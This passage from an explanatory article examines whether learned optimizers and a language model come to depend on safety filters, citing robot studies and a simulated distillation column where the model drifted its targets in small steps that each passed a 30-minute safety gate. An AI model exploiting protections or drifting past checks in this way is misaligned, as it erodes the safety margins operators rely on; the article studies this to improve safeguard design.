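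Another type of checker simulated the backup controller's path ahead. When the researchers switched it off, success fell from 92% to 34%. With a penalty for interventions during training, success fell less, from 73% to 46%. On the pendulum, agents trained with the same algorithm and type of checker did equally well without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" come to rely on the checker, and that whether they do depends partly on the random seed, the number that starts the random choices in training. An owner who retrains an optimizer every month would therefore have to test every version.

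### Newer evidence on dependence

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms the risk and offers ways to reduce it. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal while a filter steered it around an obstacle. With the filter off, the robot drove through the obstacle, having learned to assign a high value to the space inside it. When the researchers instead faded the filter out during training, the robot learned to avoid the obstacle on its own.

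Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found a more extreme case in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. Three simulated robots trained with a standard algorithm behind a filter still reached all their goals when the filter was removed, but they collided in 98.3% of episodes. The filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data. The researchers then trained robots to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states, and those robots had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. With 16 robots, more than they had trained with, collisions occurred in 7% of episodes. In *CBF-RL*, Ames and co-authors (2025) trained a humanoid robot with both a filter and a modified reward, and it then climbed stairs without the filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues tested that approach on several robots with a local view, the robots collided in up to 44% of episodes.

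A checker can also change what a policy does while the checker is still in place. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a program learned how to control a machine and how long to wait before its next action. On a pendulum, it waited an average of 0.385 seconds when trained with a checker and an associated penalty, and 0.266 seconds without them. The extra protection let the program act less often, much as Sagan expects people to reduce their effort when they have extra protection.

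The best reply is that a plant has no reason to remove its protection. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a perfect filter does not reduce final performance if the same filter stays on afterwards. A perfect filter blocks every action after which the system could no longer be kept safe, and no others. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adds that a policy trained this way can learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

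The reactor's trip is not perfect, though, and this theorem, like the Simplex guarantee, does not limit how often the protection has to act. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter repeatedly triggered it.

Dependence could cause trouble sooner with the fixed setpoint limits. An optimizer that trained behind a cap of 82 °C gets the same result from requesting 82 °C or 95 °C, so it may request 95 °C all year. The log of blocked setpoints would then be useless as a warning because it would always be full, and if someone bypassed the cap, the reactor would heat toward its trip point. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an unsafe policy keeps its filter constantly active. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) reports that agents learn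 to avoid blocked actions when training penalizes them. An owner could add such a penalty and then test the optimizer in simulation with the cap removed.

### A language model on a simulated distillation column

The robots and spacecraft are very different from a chemical plant. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) studies a more similar system, a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids into a top and a bottom product. Rosenthal let a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, set the column's purity targets and compared four configurations.

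| Configuration | Source of the purity targets | Controller that follows them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional loops | Operator, fixed | Ordinary feedback loops |
| Predictive control | Operator, fixed | Model predictive controller |
| Language model | Model, every five minutes | The same predictive controller |
| Language model with gate | Model, after a check by the gate | The same predictive controller |

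The gate is a rule-based program. It copies the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checks nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and compositions, and valve range. If the copy breaks a constraint, the gate blocks the proposal and uses the last accepted targets.

Without the gate, the language model brought the column to its targets from an unusual starting state with about a third of the error of predictive control, but it was about ten times worse at holding the column steady against disturbances. A second model was also worse at this, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

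Rosenthal then tested the gate in 250 simulated runs of up to an hour. Of these, 200 used the gate, covering four operating points, five scenarios and ten random seeds, and 50 ran without it for comparison. The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, nearly a third.

In 534 of the 590 cases, the operator's target for the top product, a purity of 0.99, caused the problem because it was also the gate's upper limit. The predictive controller settled less than 0.001 above the target, and the gate counted this as a violation. Neither the target nor the overshoot came from the language model. At one operating point where the model had behaved well, the gate blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs, although that proposal was the operator's own target. There was no earlier target to fall back on, so every run ended immediately.

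Rosenthal also reports that the gate corrected 318 harmful proposals. These overlap with the 534, because he sorted the same 590 blocks in two ways.

| Sorted by cause | Blocks | Sorted by result | Blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target on the limit | 534 | Replaced a proposal that departed from the operator's target | 318 |
| Other constraint | 56 | Replaced the operator's target with itself | 221 |
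| | | Ended the run at the first step | 51 |
| Total | 590 | Total | 590 |

Only 56 blocks had another cause, and one of those ended a run, so at least 263 of the 318 corrections happened when the target lay on the limit. The gate would have blocked the right target in the same situation, so much of its success in correcting the model was a side effect of a badly placed limit. "Harmful" here means that the proposals made the column follow its target less closely, for example by making the top product slightly too pure, which would not hurt anyone.

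A more worrying failure occurred in the other blocks, at one operating point. After a rise in the feed, the language model took the disturbed state of the column as its new target in six of ten runs, then kept moving the target as the purity drifted further from the operator's specification. The gate reduced the worst tracking error there from 11.46 to 0.774, compared with about 0.38 for predictive control across the full range of operating points. But it let the first steps of the drift through, because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the gate limited the error but did not return the column to the specification. Adding one line to the model's instructions eliminated the failure in all ten runs.

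Both sides can cite this experiment. Most interventions resulted from human design choices and conventional control, as defenders would expect. The drift fits the critics' account better, because the same mistake recurred in more than half of the runs, in small steps that each passed the check.

The results apply to the reactor only by analogy. The gate is control-layer software, not a safety instrumented system, so its 590 interventions are not demands on a trip. It also made its predictions with an exact copy of the simulated column, and no real plant has such an exact model. Nobody had trained the language model on this column, so the experiment cannot show how a reward or a trip penalty would shape its behavior.

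### The same error at every site

A vendor can install one trained model at many plants, and a flaw in the model then affects all of them. Suppose 100 identical reactors receive an update that runs them cold, at 60 °C, for a month before anyone notices. If each reactor has an expected 0.001 vessel bursts a year at that temperature, the expected total for the month is about 0.008. The design limit for all 100 reactors together is 0.001 a year, so the month would carry about as much risk as the limit permits in eight years.

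Direct evidence for this concern is thin, and the two observations that follow do not come from working plants. Rosenthal saw the drifting failure in a second language model given the same instructions, which suggests that switching models may not remove a shared error. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint, inputs designed to fool one AI model often fool others too.

Conventional equipment has the same problem, as Salem's two identical breakers showed. Sharing a model also means that a trip at one site can warn all the others, and one correction can reach every plant. The owner gets these benefits only if updates arrive in stages. If only one reactor ran the new version for the first month, the expected number of burst vessels in that month would be about 0.0001 instead of 0.008, and someone would have time to notice the low temperature.

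### Data that would settle the question

Separating the effect of learning from that of optimizing would require comparing similar plants run by human operators, conventional optimizers and learned optimizers. The plants would have to run at about the same distance from their trip settings, or the comparison would mostly measure how hard each owner pushed production. The record of each demand on the protection system should include the temperature, feed rate, estimated amount of unreacted material and optimizer version.

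Such records could show whether a learned optimizer keeps causing the same kind of upset. If a reactor has 20 equally likely kinds of upset, the chance that three demands in a row are of the same kind is one in 400. Even a few trips from the same unusual state would therefore be informative, whereas detecting a change in the demand rate takes many more trips. A faulty instrument can also cause the same trip repeatedly, so the conventional plants are needed for comparison here too.

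No company or regulator appears to have published such data, and they may not exist. Plants keep trip logs, but a log that records only time and pressure would not show which state the optimizer had chosen. In the meantime, an owner could train the same optimizer in simulation with several trip penalties and see whether it moves toward the trip setting or into states that the hazard study never covered.
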